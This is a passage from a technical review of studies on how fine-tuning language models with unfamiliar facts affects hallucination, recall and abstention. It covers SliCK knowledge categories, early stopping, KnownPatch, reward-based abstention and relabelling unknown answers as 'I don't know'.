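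The probe ranked answers better than any external score for every model and relation. The gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. P(True) was the best external score throughout. In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For roughly one in six of these, or 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one once it was supplied. The share of all questions was 7.2% under stricter conditions, which also required the model to give the reference answer a probability below 1%.

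It is debatable whether a model knows an answer just because a probe ranks it first. If the list has only four wrong answers, a random ranking would put a given correct answer above all of them one time in five, so luck may explain some cases with short lists. The probe's score for "Volvo" was 0.080, barely above the 0.065 for "BMW Group". However, a bias towards answers that the model readily produces cannot explain the result. The correct examples in the probe's training set were the model's own greedy answers, whereas the correct answers in these cases were ones the model never gave. Gekhman and colleagues tested only one wording of each question and no model above 9 billion parameters.

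Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, studied larger models without access to their activations. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and wrote ten questions about each. To test whether a model encodes (stores) a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the point where the answer appears. The passages are about 100 words long and closely resemble what the model probably saw in pretraining. The model had two tasks, finishing the sentence and answering a question, and gave eight replies to each. They counted the fact as encoded if more than half of the gradable replies were right in at least one task.

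To know the fact, it must pass four questions without the passage, again with more than half of the gradable replies right. Two run in the direction of the original text and two in reverse. A model may be able to say where Oasis played their first gig, for example, but not which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The researchers ran the four questions with and without thinking, meaning intermediate text that the model writes before its answer. The combinations give five profiles:

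| Profile | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |

The strongest of the 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall 26–34% of the facts (the paper's introduction gives 25–33%). With thinking, the figure fell to 11–12%. The smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, failed to encode 85% of the facts, while the largest, with 27 billion, failed to encode 23%.

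Some of the gap between encoding and knowing comes from the definitions, because a model needs to pass only one of two tasks to count as encoding a fact but must answer all four questions correctly to count as knowing it. If a model answered each question correctly 92% of the time, independently of the others, it would fail the full test for 28% of the facts. But the definitions can't explain the whole gap, since GPT-5 recalled only 82.9% of the facts it encoded on questions in the original direction and 74% on reverse ones. The wording of the questions made no significant difference, which is reassuring about SliCK because it uses only one wording per question.

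In the same data, popularity is only a rough guide to whether a model knows a fact. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages with facts from the least viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it encoded and 63.3% of the rare ones. It therefore encoded and directly recalled about 60% of all the rare facts, so a rule that labelled them all unknown would have been wrong about most of them.

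### What the label "Unknown" covers

Under SliCK, Unknown means that the model did not produce the answer in 170 attempts with short prompts. A small model that fails this way probably lacks the fact, but the strongest models that Calderon and colleagues tested store most of the facts they fail to produce. Neither later study examined PaLM 2-S, so we don't know how many of its Unknown questions concern facts it stores.

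The fine-tuning loss depends only on an answer's probability, so it does not distinguish an answer the model has stored but is unlikely to give from one it has not stored at all. Training may still affect the model differently in the two cases. It might only strengthen an existing link to a stored answer, whereas the model has to learn an absent answer as new information. Only the second case clearly trains the model to assert something it has no basis for. Experiments that put both cases under one label measure an average of the two effects.

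Whether a model is labeled as knowing a fact can also depend on whether it reasons before answering. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off, which kept the stored knowledge the same in both conditions. Each model answered 1,000 questions from EntityQuestions and 1,000 from SimpleQA-Verified, a harder set of factual questions, with up to 100 answers sampled per question. Reasoning raised the share of questions with at least one correct answer for every model on both sets, and in some cases nearly doubled it. The gap often widened as the number of samples grew, so a test without reasoning cannot make up the difference by drawing more answers.

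Most of these questions need no chain of deductions, so the researchers looked for other reasons why reasoning helps. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. On SimpleQA-Verified, single-answer accuracy was 20.6% without reasoning, 26.2% with the repeated phrase and 27.9% with ordinary reasoning. A single "Let me think." helped less than the repeated version, which suggests that the model uses the extra tokens for computation whatever the words are. The content of the reasoning also matters. Without reasoning, the model gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. The researchers then took related facts from the model's own reasoning, chiefly the earlier kings, and supplied them with the answer removed. The model correctly answered Birendra.

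Reasoning can also lead to wrong answers. On SimpleQA-Verified, reasoning ended in a right answer 41.4% of the time when all its facts were correct and 26.4% of the time when it contained at least one false statement. Harder questions explain part of this difference, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question. A correct answer after reasoning does not always mean that the model recalled the fact. In the study by Calderon and colleagues, thinking enabled models designed for it to answer correctly on 40–65% of the facts they encoded but did not directly know. It did the same for 5–20% of the facts they did not appear to encode, some of which they may have inferred or guessed.

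Researchers testing whether a model knows a fact should report whether it could reason before answering, and this setting should match the fine-tuning demonstrations. If a demonstration contains only a short answer, the model has to learn to answer directly, so it should be tested without reasoning. If the demonstration includes reasoning, a test without it would label as unknown some facts that the model could have recalled by reasoning. Even a test with reasoning may understate what a model can recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) evaluated four reasoning models on TriviaQA and Natural Questions and found that, by default, they do not reason as well as they can when recalling facts. Further reinforcement learning improved their access to facts they already stored, so a fact labelled unknown before such training may pass the same test afterwards.

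## Experiments that fine-tune models on unknown facts

Once every question has a label, researchers can choose how many unknown facts go into a training set and measure the effect on facts the model already knows. Gekhman and colleagues did this with PaLM 2-S in 2024, and several later experiments use parts of their design.

### Varying the share of unknown facts

Each training set had exactly 6,142 questions from 12 of the 24 EntityQuestions relations, chosen at random. This number is the sum of the sizes of the smallest SliCK category in each relation, which made it possible to build sets of equal size from each of the four categories. The share of Unknown questions ranged from none to all across the training sets, but within a set it was the same for every relation. In a half-Unknown set, for example, half the questions about birthplaces and half the questions about capitals were Unknown.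 The remaining questions came from the three known categories.

Each run updated all the model's weights for 50 epochs, or passes through the training set. By the end, the model answered every training question correctly. The researchers tested it after each epoch on a separate development set. They reported results for epoch 50 and for the epoch with the best development score, usually between the fifth and the tenth. Choosing the best-scoring epoch is called early stopping.

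All the training sets were the same size, so a set with more unknown facts had fewer known ones, and a lower score might reflect only the missing known examples. As a control, the researchers deleted the Unknown examples from each set and trained again on the rest. If the model scored the same without them, the unknown facts were useless but harmless, and if it scored higher, they were harmful.

### Slow to learn, harmful once learned

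The model fitted the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. At the early stopping point, it correctly answered most of the known training questions but only a small fraction of the unknown ones.

Up to that point, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because deleting them barely changed the test score. A developer who stops training there has only wasted some computation.

The model trained on the half-unknown set got worse with further training, its test accuracy falling from 43.0% at early stopping to 38.8% at epoch 50. At epoch 50, every model trained on a mixed set scored lower than one trained on the same set without its Unknown examples, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown examples. Models trained on the known part alone lost very little accuracy between early stopping and epoch 50, so longer training alone cannot explain the drop. Learning rates ten times higher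 and ten times lower gave similar results.

Gekhman and colleagues then fitted a linear formula to the scores from all the sets after each epoch:

$$\text{test accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

Here *N* is the size of the training set, and the other two counts are the numbers of known and unknown training examples that the model answers correctly at that point in training. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in test accuracy (R² = 0.86).

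If, early in training on the half-unknown set, the model has fitted 90% of the known examples and 10% of the unknown ones, these make up 0.45 and 0.05 of the whole set, and the predicted accuracy is 36.9 + 3.3 − 0.4 = 39.8%. By epoch 50 the model has fitted everything, so both shares are 0.5 and the prediction is 36.9 + 3.65 − 4.15 = 36.4%. The predicted fall is therefore 3.4 points, compared with a measured fall of 4.2. Both predictions are two to three points below the measured scores, so the formula predicts the change in accuracy better than the accuracy itself. The fit may also be less reliable than it looks, because scores from successive epochs of the same run are not independent.

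### Which answers the model loses

The researchers also trained models on one category at a time, using 6,142 examples each time. The table gives accuracy in percent at early stopping and then at epoch 50. "Natural mix" is a set that contains the categories in the same proportions as EntityQuestions.

| Training set | All test questions | HighlyKnown | MaybeKnown | WeaklyKnown | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
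| HighlyKnown only | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 | 60.1 → 58.8 | 9.0 → 8.5 | 0.6 → 0.7 |
| MaybeKnown only | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 | 69.9 → 68.2 | 12.1 → 12.9 | 1.0 → 1.3 |
| WeaklyKnown only | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 | 59.2 → 55.8 | 8.6 → 17.2 | 0.4 → 2.2 |
| Unknown only | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 | 52.9 → 36.6 | 6.5 → 12.2 | 0.6 → 3.2 |
| Natural mix | 43.5 → 41.8 | 98.0 → 95.5 | 67.6 → 61.7 | 14.1 → 14.8 | 1.8 → 2.5 |

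In the fourth row, after 50 epochs on Unknown facts alone, accuracy on HighlyKnown questions dropped from 95.6% to 55.8%. The base model had answered these questions correctly under every prompt. The test set has 2,464 of them, so the fine-tuned model answered about 980 fewer correctly. It also lost about 440 correct answers on MaybeKnown questions and gained about 200 in the two lowest categories.

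Those gains do not necessarily mean that the model learned anything useful. None of the model's greedy answers to a WeaklyKnown question are correct before fine-tuning, so disrupting them can only raise its score, while the same disruption can only lower the score on a HighlyKnown question. But not all fine-tuning causes this disruption, since models trained on HighlyKnown or MaybeKnown facts kept at least 97.5% of the HighlyKnown answers.

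The damage also reached kinds of question that were missing from the training data. Of the 12 relations they had not used for training, Gekhman and colleagues discarded five that were too close to the training relations. Place of death, for example, is related to place of birth. The other seven, which include who founded an organisation and who wrote a book, supplied 5,848 test questions. For these the fitted formula was

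$$\text{test accuracy} = 36.2 + 3.2\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 3.0\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

with an R² of 0.95. The higher R² means that the scores lie closer to the line, not that the effect is stronger. The harm per unknown fact was in fact less than half as large, and the biggest drop in accuracy was about 6 points, compared with 14 on the familiar relations.

Gekhman and colleagues take this transfer as a sign that the model learned a behaviour, giving answers that have no basis in what it knows. This explanation is reasonable but incomplete. A model with a habit of answering every question would still answer when asked who founded Science of Mind, so the habit does not explain why it stops naming Ernest Holmes. Either the habit includes ignoring stored facts, or the weight changes damaged those facts directly, and accuracy scores cannot show which.

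### Facts the model half knows

Fine-tuning on HighlyKnown examples, the facts that the model knows best, was safe but gave an overall accuracy of only 40.5%, against 43.6% for MaybeKnown examples. Most of the difference came from MaybeKnown test questions, on which the model trained on MaybeKnown examples scored almost 10 points higher. Its accuracy on HighlyKnown questions was slightly lower, but that difference was not statistically significant.

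A likely reason is that the loss on a HighlyKnown example is close to zero once the model has learned the format, so there is little left to learn from it. A MaybeKnown example trains the model to produce an answer that it knows but gives unreliably. This counts against a strong version of the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that fine-tuning teaches little more than style and format. If that version were correct, 6,142 HighlyKnown examples should have been enough.

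With early stopping, fine-tuning on the natural mix gave the same accuracy as fine-tuning on MaybeKnown examples alone (43.5%), so a developer need not isolate the MaybeKnown examples to reach that accuracy. By epoch 50, accuracy had dropped to 41.8% with the natural mix but was still 43.2% with MaybeKnown examples alone.

Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Learning*, built a training method on this result. They used Qwen2-7B and LLaMA3-8B with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. In the first stage they trained only on MaybeKnown facts, then reclassified all of the roughly 169,000 training questions. Some facts not used in the first stage had become easier to recall. In Qwen2, 7,980 of the 25,986 WeaklyKnown facts and 2,459 of the 71,855 Unknown facts had moved up to MaybeKnown or HighlyKnown. In the second stage they trained on everything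 that was now MaybeKnown, along with a 20% sample of the HighlyKnown facts to prevent forgetting.

Some of the movement was chance. When Li and colleagues tested the untrained Qwen2 twice, 5,285 facts moved from the two lowest categories to MaybeKnown. After the first stage of training, 6,821 did. Moves all the way to HighlyKnown are better evidence of an effect from training, since 3,618 facts moved there after training and none did in the repeat test.

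The second stage raised test accuracy from 32.98% to 33.80% for Qwen2 and from 39.16% to 39.59% for LLaMA3. A third round did not improve accuracy further. The paper's abstract reports a 24% increase in the knowledge acquired, based on the gain in HighlyKnown training facts, which was about 15,500 after one stage and 19,300 after two. The total number of HighlyKnown facts rose by 7.5%.

The method never trains on a fact while it is still classed as Unknown, so it can't show whether training on such facts does harm. Its results are, however, less favorable to MaybeKnown examples than the earlier results with PaLM 2-S. After the first stage, Qwen2 correctly answered only 85.0% of HighlyKnown test questions, whereas PaLM 2-S answered 98.4% after training on the same kind of examples. The two experiments differ in model, training method and amount of data, and any of these could explain the gap.

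### Stopping early or removing examples

Based on these results, developers can use early stopping as a precaution. It requires only a development set, but it applies one stopping point to everything the model is learning. Gekhman and colleagues point out that a real fine-tuning set covers many tasks, and that the best stopping point may differ between them.

The alternative is to filter out every example with an unknown answer. In their experiments, filtering shrank the training set but did not lower accuracy at early stopping, and it removed most of the risk of training for too long. However, labeling the examples takes computation, and filtering discards examples that could have taught the model to express uncertainty, as in the "I don't know" experiment described earlier. According to Gekhman and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3 applied a similar idea by keeping their instruction-tuning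 examples in line with the model's pretraining knowledge.

It was uncertain in 2024 how far this advice generalises. The study tested one model on one-line answers, and the researchers did not mix in other tasks, such as writing or coding, as a developer would. Accuracy was also an indirect measure of hallucination. No demonstration in the main experiments showed the model declining to answer, so when it stopped answering a question correctly, it normally gave a false answer instead. But accuracy hardly reflects unfounded answers, as noted earlier.

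### Multiple-choice questions

An experiment from a few months earlier used a different kind of question and more models. Ren, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning or Self-aligning?*, fine-tuned Llama 2 at three sizes, up to 70 billion parameters, and Mistral 7B on multiple-choice questions in medicine, history, engineering and law. They gave each base model a few solved examples and recorded its choice for every question. From these choices they built three training sets of equal size:

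- questions that the model had answered correctly, with the correct answers
- questions that it had answered wrongly, with the correct answers
- the same questions as in the second set, with the model's own wrong answers

The training data also included general instruction data, and training ran for three epochs. Models trained on the first set beat those trained on the second by an average of 11.3 points on held-out questions from the same source, 14.6 points on MMLU questions in the same field, and 14.6 points on MMLU questions in other fields.

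The first comparison has a weakness because questions that a model gets wrong are usually harder and may be worse in other ways. The third set removes this difference by using the same questions as the second. Models trained on their own wrong answers still scored higher than models trained on the correct ones, by averages of 5.3, 9.8 and 7.0 points on the three kinds of test. Three of the 48 comparisons are exceptions, although Ren and colleagues say that the result held in every case. In the largest exception, Llama 2 7B scored 4.8 points higher on engineering when trained on the correct answers.

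In another test, they asked GPT-3.5 to write out the knowledge needed for each question in the second set and added it to the prompt. The model could then learn to answer from the prompt instead of memorising a new fact. Average accuracy for three of the models rose from 35.6% to 42.8%.

In the second set, the correct option is by construction never the one the model preferred, so training on these multiple-choice questions may teach a model to avoid its first choice. That would lower its score on questions it knows even if learning new facts did no harm. The result therefore supports the general claim that unfamiliar examples are risky, but it is weaker evidence about why. It also does not imply that a training set should match the model's existing answers completely. When Ren and colleagues mixed the second and third sets in different proportions, a mixture usually worked best, and the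 best proportion varied by model and subject.

### Separating the kinds of fact

Gekhman and colleagues kept the share of unknown facts equal across relations, so their experiment could not show whether the distribution of those facts matters. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines this question using 3,000 invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a major. Darreus Hsiao, for example, majored in dentistry.

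The researchers first continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on biographies of 2,000 of these people, leaving the remaining 1,000 unknown. They used half of the 2,000 for fine-tuning examples and kept the other half for testing. "Known" facts are those the model had read repeatedly, including some it could not recall.

They then fine-tuned one model on known facts of all four types, and four others on data in which all facts of one type were about unknown people. The table shows accuracy in percent after three epochs. The last column shows accuracy on 1,000 questions from EntityQuestions in the HighlyKnown and MaybeKnown categories.

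| Type trained on unknown people | Birth year | Death year | Major | University | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.9 | 65.0 | 51.9 | 44.2 | 19.9 |
| Birth year | 25.2 | 61.8 | 51.3 | 43.0 | 17.9 |
| Death year | 52.1 | 32.2 | 51.1 | 42.6 | 16.8 |
| Major | 53.9 | 62.7 | 24.4 | 44.5 | 16.5 |
| University | 52.8 | 63.5 | 50.8 | 17.9 | 14.3 |

Accuracy on the affected type fell by half or more, while the other three types hardly changed, probably because the training data still included known facts of those types. It included no such facts for EntityQuestions, where accuracy fell by two to six points. But even the model trained only on known facts scored 19.9% on these questions, which the researchers had chosen because the model could answer them at least some of the time. Most of the loss on EntityQuestions therefore probably came from something other than unknown facts,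 perhaps the extra pretraining or the narrow range of fine-tuning questions.

Dang and colleagues next varied the share of unknown facts within a single type from 5% to 100%. When they kept the remaining known facts of that type, accuracy declined slowly at first, then sharply once unknown facts dominated. When they removed the remaining known facts, even a small number of unknown ones severely reduced accuracy. Part of this drop may have occurred because the model had no known examples of that type of question to learn from. Either way, a developer who looks only at the overall share of unknown facts can misjudge the risk. A training set that is 98% familiar may still harm the model's answers about record labels if every fact about record labels in it is unfamiliar.

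The pattern also appeared with real facts. In an experiment with 500 examples for each of four EntityQuestions relations, accuracy on the relation whose examples were all unknown fell by an average of 37% relative to the model trained only on known examples, compared with 3% on the other three relations.

### How the damage spreads

Dang and colleagues also trained models on questions that require a step of reasoning, such as the year of the tenth anniversary of someone's death. When the training questions for this task were about unknown people, accuracy on it fell from 67.7% to 9.1%, while accuracy on the other reasoning tasks changed little. They report that accuracy fell more on plain factual questions than on the other reasoning tasks. But most of the average loss on plain questions of the same type comes from questions about majors. Scores on those ranged from 15.7% to 35.5% depending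 on which reasoning task used unknown people, compared with 29.7% for the model trained only on known people, so the measurement seems noisy.

A cleaner test compared variants of each reasoning task. If the training question asks whether a person's birth year is odd, one variant asks in nearly the same words whether it is even, and another asks in quite different words whether it is odd. Across the 12 tasks, training on unknown people lowered performance by an average of 25.6% on the original question, 16.6% on variants with similar words and a different meaning, and 6.7% on variants with different words and the same meaning. The drop therefore carried over more to questions with similar wording than to questions with the same meaning. This may help to explain the transfer that Gekhman and colleagues saw, since all their questions were short and came from similar templates.

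To look for a cause inside the network, the researchers measured the model's attention on the person's name just before it produced the fact. Attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. Models trained on more unknown facts had less attention on the name and were less accurate.

The correlation could arise in many ways, so they added a penalty during training that kept the output of the attention layers close to what it had been before. Accuracy recovered substantially on the unknown type and on EntityQuestions, which suggests that changes in attention contribute to the errors. But on EntityQuestions, attention to the name fell further under the penalty even though accuracy improved, so the result does not show that reduced attention to the name is the whole explanation. The penalty also lowered accuracy by 3.67% when all the training facts were known.

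The researchers also found that the order of the data matters. Their method, KnownPatch, trains on unknown facts of every type and saves a small batch of known facts for the end. When known facts made up 20% of the data, accuracy on the invented people came close to that of a model trained only on known facts, and was lower when the same data was shuffled. KnownPatch also helped with types of fact that were missing from the final batch, so it does more than reinforce particular answers.

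### When the harm begins

The later experiments differ on when the harm occurs, which matters because early stopping works only if it occurs late in training. Kaplan and colleagues reproduced the 2024 pattern in Qwen 2.5, at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and in Llama 3.1 8B. In the smallest model, accuracy peaked at 93% before the 15-point loss described earlier, which came only as the model learned the unknown facts. Accuracy stayed level when the training set contained no unknown facts.

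Dang and colleagues found damage much sooner. After one epoch, accuracy on the unknown type was 52% lower, in relative terms, than the all-known model's. After 20 epochs, when the model had learned more than 95% of the unknown facts, the gap was 49%. Small size does not explain the drop, since Qwen3-8B lost 81% and Qwen2.5-32B lost 74% after one epoch. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) describes a similar sequence, in which fine-tuning on new individuals quickly lowered accuracy on individuals learned in pretraining, while the new facts took longer to learn.

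Differences in design may explain much of the conflict. Dang and colleagues tested facts that the model had only recently acquired, which may be more fragile than facts from the original pretraining. They also replaced all the known examples of one type, so their result combines the harm from adding unknown facts with the harm from removing known ones. The deletion control in the 2024 study separates these two effects. Even so, PaLM 2-S trained only on Unknown facts still answered 95.6% of HighlyKnown questions at early stopping, which is hard to reconcile with losses of more than half after one epoch. Developers therefore can't assume that a short run is safe. During training, they can test the model on held-out known facts of each type separately, because a collapse in one type could go unnoticed in an average over all types.

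## What models answer when they do not know

The experiments so far mainly measured answers to questions about known facts, but Kang and colleagues studied questions that a model could never answer. They hypothesized that a fine-tuned model answers an unfamiliar question with the kind of response it saw in its unfamiliar training examples. The model would confidently give a name if those examples did so for unknown facts, and would abstain if they ended in "I don't know".

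### The fallback distribution

For a familiar training question, the base model already links the question to its answer, and fine-tuning only has to strengthen the link. For an unfamiliar question there is no such link, but the model can still lower its loss by finding one distribution of responses that does fairly well on all unfamiliar questions at once. Kang and colleagues call this an intelligent "blind guess" and define it as

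$$P_{\text{unf}}(y) = \arg\min_{P(y)} \sum_{(x_i,\, s_i) \in D_{\text{unf}}} L(P(y), s_i)$$

Here *D*_unf is the set of unfamiliar training examples, *x*ᵢ is a question, *L* is the training loss, and *s*ᵢ is the target response in SFT or the reward function in RL. The distribution *P*(*y*) does not depend on *x*, so the guess is the same for every question.

In SFT, the best blind guess is the distribution of targets across the unfamiliar examples. Suppose response *k* is the target in *n*ₖ of the *N* unfamiliar examples. A distribution that gives it probability *p*ₖ has a total loss of −Σ *n*ₖ ln *p*ₖ. Raising *p*ₖ lowers the loss at a rate of *n*ₖ/*p*ₖ, but the added probability must come from other responses. At the minimum, moving probability between responses cannot lower the loss, so *n*ₖ/*p*ₖ is the same for every response. Since the probabilities sum to 1, *p*ₖ = *n*ₖ/*N*.

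If the answers to the unfamiliar questions in a multiple-choice set are half B and half C, guessing all four letters equally gives an average loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. Guessing only B and C, equally often, gives ln 2, or about 0.69. A model can therefore halve its loss on these questions by learning to guess B and C, without learning which questions have which answer.

The formula is a simplification. With enough training, a model memorises the answers to the training questions, as PaLM 2-S did by epoch 50, and no longer has to guess blindly on them. A model can also use the wording of a question to narrow its guess. "Where is Benedict located?" requires a place, but a guess that ignored the question would sometimes name a person. The formula would be more realistic with a separate fallback for each type of question.

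### Changing the unfamiliar examples

Kang and colleagues tested the hypothesis on Llama 2 7B. They varied the responses in the unfamiliar examples, kept all other training details fixed, and compared how the models answered new questions of varying familiarity.

The MMLU experiment used two training sets, each half familiar and half unfamiliar, and trained one model on each. In the first set, the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second, the familiar half had the same even spread, but the unfamiliar half had 50% B and 50% C. Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached 25% for each letter, while the second model's approached 50% B and 50% C, even when the correct answer was A or D. A general preference for B and C would have shown up on familiar questions too.

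This result is slightly harder to interpret because familiarity is measured by the probability that the base model gives to the correct letter. A question therefore counts as very unfamiliar whether the base model is confidently wrong or has no idea. The averages do not show whether fine-tuning leads the model to adopt the fallback as readily in the first case as in the second.

For TriviaQA, the researchers compared three sets of labels:

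- **True answers:** every question has its correct answer.
- **Matched refusals:** unfamiliar questions have the answer "I don't know", and the rest have their correct answers.
- **Random refusals:** the same number of questions have "I don't know", but the researchers chose them at random.

When fine-tuned on true answers, the model gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. When fine-tuned on matched refusals, it increasingly wrote "I don't know" instead. When fine-tuned on random refusals, it responded the same way regardless of how unfamiliar the questions were. Kang and colleagues later found that Mistral 7B also falls back on the responses in its unfamiliar fine-tuning examples.

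The random labels are the most informative part of the experiment because they change which questions get refusals without changing how many do. If 400 of 1,000 training questions are unfamiliar, matched labelling puts all 400 refusals on those questions, while random labelling puts about 160 on them and 240 on familiar ones. Only the matched refusals taught the model to abstain selectively, so the number of refusals alone can't explain the result. The random labels correspond to the demonstrator in the imitation argument whose gaps in knowledge are unrelated to the model's.

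The result also implies that the base model has some usable signal of whether a question is familiar. The matched training set does not label which questions the model can answer, yet the model learned a rule that carried over to new questions. The signal may reflect what the model knows or something cruder, such as how obscure the question's subject is.

All of these training sets included unfamiliar examples. The experiments therefore show that the content of those examples affects what a model answers when it does not know, but not what it answers if it was trained without them. If the unfamiliar examples are removed and every remaining example contains an answer, the model will probably still answer every question.

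### How rewards set the fallback

In RL, the best blind guess is the response with the highest average reward over the unfamiliar examples. Suppose a correct answer earns *R*_c, a wrong one *R*_w and an abstention *R*_a. A model that is right with probability *p* gains by answering when

$$p\,R_c + (1-p)\,R_w > R_a, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{R_a - R_w}{R_c - R_w}$$

Kang and colleagues gave +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. When abstaining earned 0, the break-even confidence was 60%. A random guess among four options earns −1.75 on average, so a model that can only guess at random scores higher by abstaining. When abstaining also earned −3, any guess with some chance of being right had a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues propose the same kind of threshold for benchmarks, with a penalty of *t*/(1−*t*) points for each point a correct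 answer earns. Setting *t* = 0.6 gives the 3-to-2 ratio used here.

As predicted, models trained with the −3 penalty for abstaining increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions, while the others increasingly abstained. The researchers did not test whether the switch between guessing and abstaining happened at 60% confidence. They also started from models that already abstained on 40% of TriviaQA questions or 50% of MMLU questions, so the results do not show that RL can produce abstention in a model that never abstains.

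A reward model that supplies the scores also has gaps in its knowledge. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to judge whether an answer was correct. The models drifted towards approving any unfamiliar answer when all the unfamiliar training examples were correct, and towards rejecting any unfamiliar answer when all of them were wrong. Approving a false claim is more harmful than rejecting a true one, because it trains the language model to make more false claims.

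The researchers wanted a reward model that tends to reject unfamiliar claims, so they trained it on text written by Llama 2 7B, the same base model they built it from. Llama mostly writes false claims about things it doesn't know, so most of the unfamiliar training examples have low scores. They compared this reward model with one trained on text from GPT-3.5, which may include true claims that Llama can't verify. The table shows the average share of true claims in responses from the language models trained with each reward model.

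| Training | Biographies | Plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 47% | 45% |
| RL, reward model trained on GPT-3.5 text | 53% | 54% |
| RL, reward model trained on Llama text | 64% | 80% |

The gain did not reduce coverage, since the model in the last row made at least as many true claims as the SFT model. For the little-known programme *Sam and Friends*, the SFT model invented a yellow dog and a boy named Jimmy, while the RL model described a series of short films with puppets, which was vaguer but closer to the truth. Caution about unfamiliar claims may not explain the whole gain. Text from Llama also resembles what the reward model had to score during RL, so its scores might have been more accurate for that reason alone.

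### Relabelling unknown facts

The matched refusals suggest a simple remedy, which is to find the unknown facts in a training set and replace their answers with "I don't know". In the relabelling test by Gekhman and colleagues described earlier, accuracy on answered questions was still 61.8% at epoch 50, although the model answered only 55.6% of the questions, down from 58.7% at early stopping. As percentages of all test questions, the results are:

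| Answers to Unknown training facts | Stopping point | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | Early stopping | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| True answer | Epoch 50 | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | Early stopping | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| "I don't know" | Epoch 50 | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

Long training reduced correct answers by 4.2 points with the original labels and by 1.9 points after relabelling. With early stopping, relabelling reduced correct answers by 6.7 points and wrong answers by 34.6 points, or about five fewer errors for each correct answer lost.

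The table also shows that the model abstained too often. Only 33% of the test questions were Unknown, so the model must have declined some that the base model had answered correctly at least once. These made up at least 8% of all test questions, and at least 11% by epoch 50. Many of them may have been WeaklyKnown, and the model would probably have got those wrong anyway. Half of the answers in the training set were refusals, which may have contributed to the excess abstention.

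Relabelling predates this test. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) had a base model answer each training question once, and treated the question as certain if the answer matched the reference and uncertain if it didn't. Its default method keeps the reference answer and adds a question about whether the model is sure, followed by "I am sure" or "I am unsure". This still trains the model to write facts it doesn't know, though it also teaches the model to flag them. The paper trained for a single epoch, which limits how many of these facts the model memorises. The name R-Tuning is often used for a variant that replaces the uncertain answers with "I don't know".

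The benefit of R-Tuning was uneven when measured by average precision, which ranks answers by the model's confidence and reaches 100% if every correct answer ranks above every wrong one. On MMLU questions from the same subjects as the training set, LLaMA-13B scored 68.9% with R-Tuning and 51.9% with ordinary fine-tuning, while LLaMA-7B scored 59.1% and 58.2%. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, LLaMA-7B scored lower with R-Tuning (74.6%) than with ordinary fine-tuning (78.1%) on subjects outside the training set.

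Zhang and colleagues also tried labelling questions by uncertainty, without reference answers. They sampled ten answers per question and marked the half of the questions with the least consistent answers as unsure. This usually worked slightly better than labelling by correctness. It also beat ordinary fine-tuning with confidence measured by the agreement among ten answers at test time, scoring 95.4% against 89.4% for LLaMA-13B on familiar ParaRel subjects. A model can apparently learn to report its uncertainty at least as well as repeated sampling can measure it, with much less computation per question.

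On questions with false premises or invented concepts, R-Tuning models refused 87–99% of the time, compared with 1–35% for models with ordinary fine-tuning. A model that refused every question would score 100%, so this test cannot detect excessive caution.

### Refusing what the model knows

The main objection to relabelling is that it makes models too cautious. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports that relabelling by correctness reduced accuracy from 45.05% to 28.57% on TriviaQA and from 24.65% to 15.93% on Natural Questions, a loss of more than a third of the model's correct answers in both cases. The paper calls this over-refusal and proposes two causes.

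Similar questions can have opposite labels. A model may know one film's director but not another's, so it is trained to answer one question with a name and a nearly identical question with "I don't know". Zhu and colleagues compared the model's internal representations of the questions and found many such pairs with a similarity above 0.97. If the model can't distinguish the two questions, it learns to refuse both some of the time.

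The other cause is that the labels go out of date. Fine-tuning makes some facts easier to recall, as Li and colleagues also found, but the training set still contains "I don't know" for them. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct on only the MMLU questions it knew best, the model's probability of the correct answer rose on 69% of the questions where it had been below one half. That figure counts even small rises, so it overstates how many questions became answerable.

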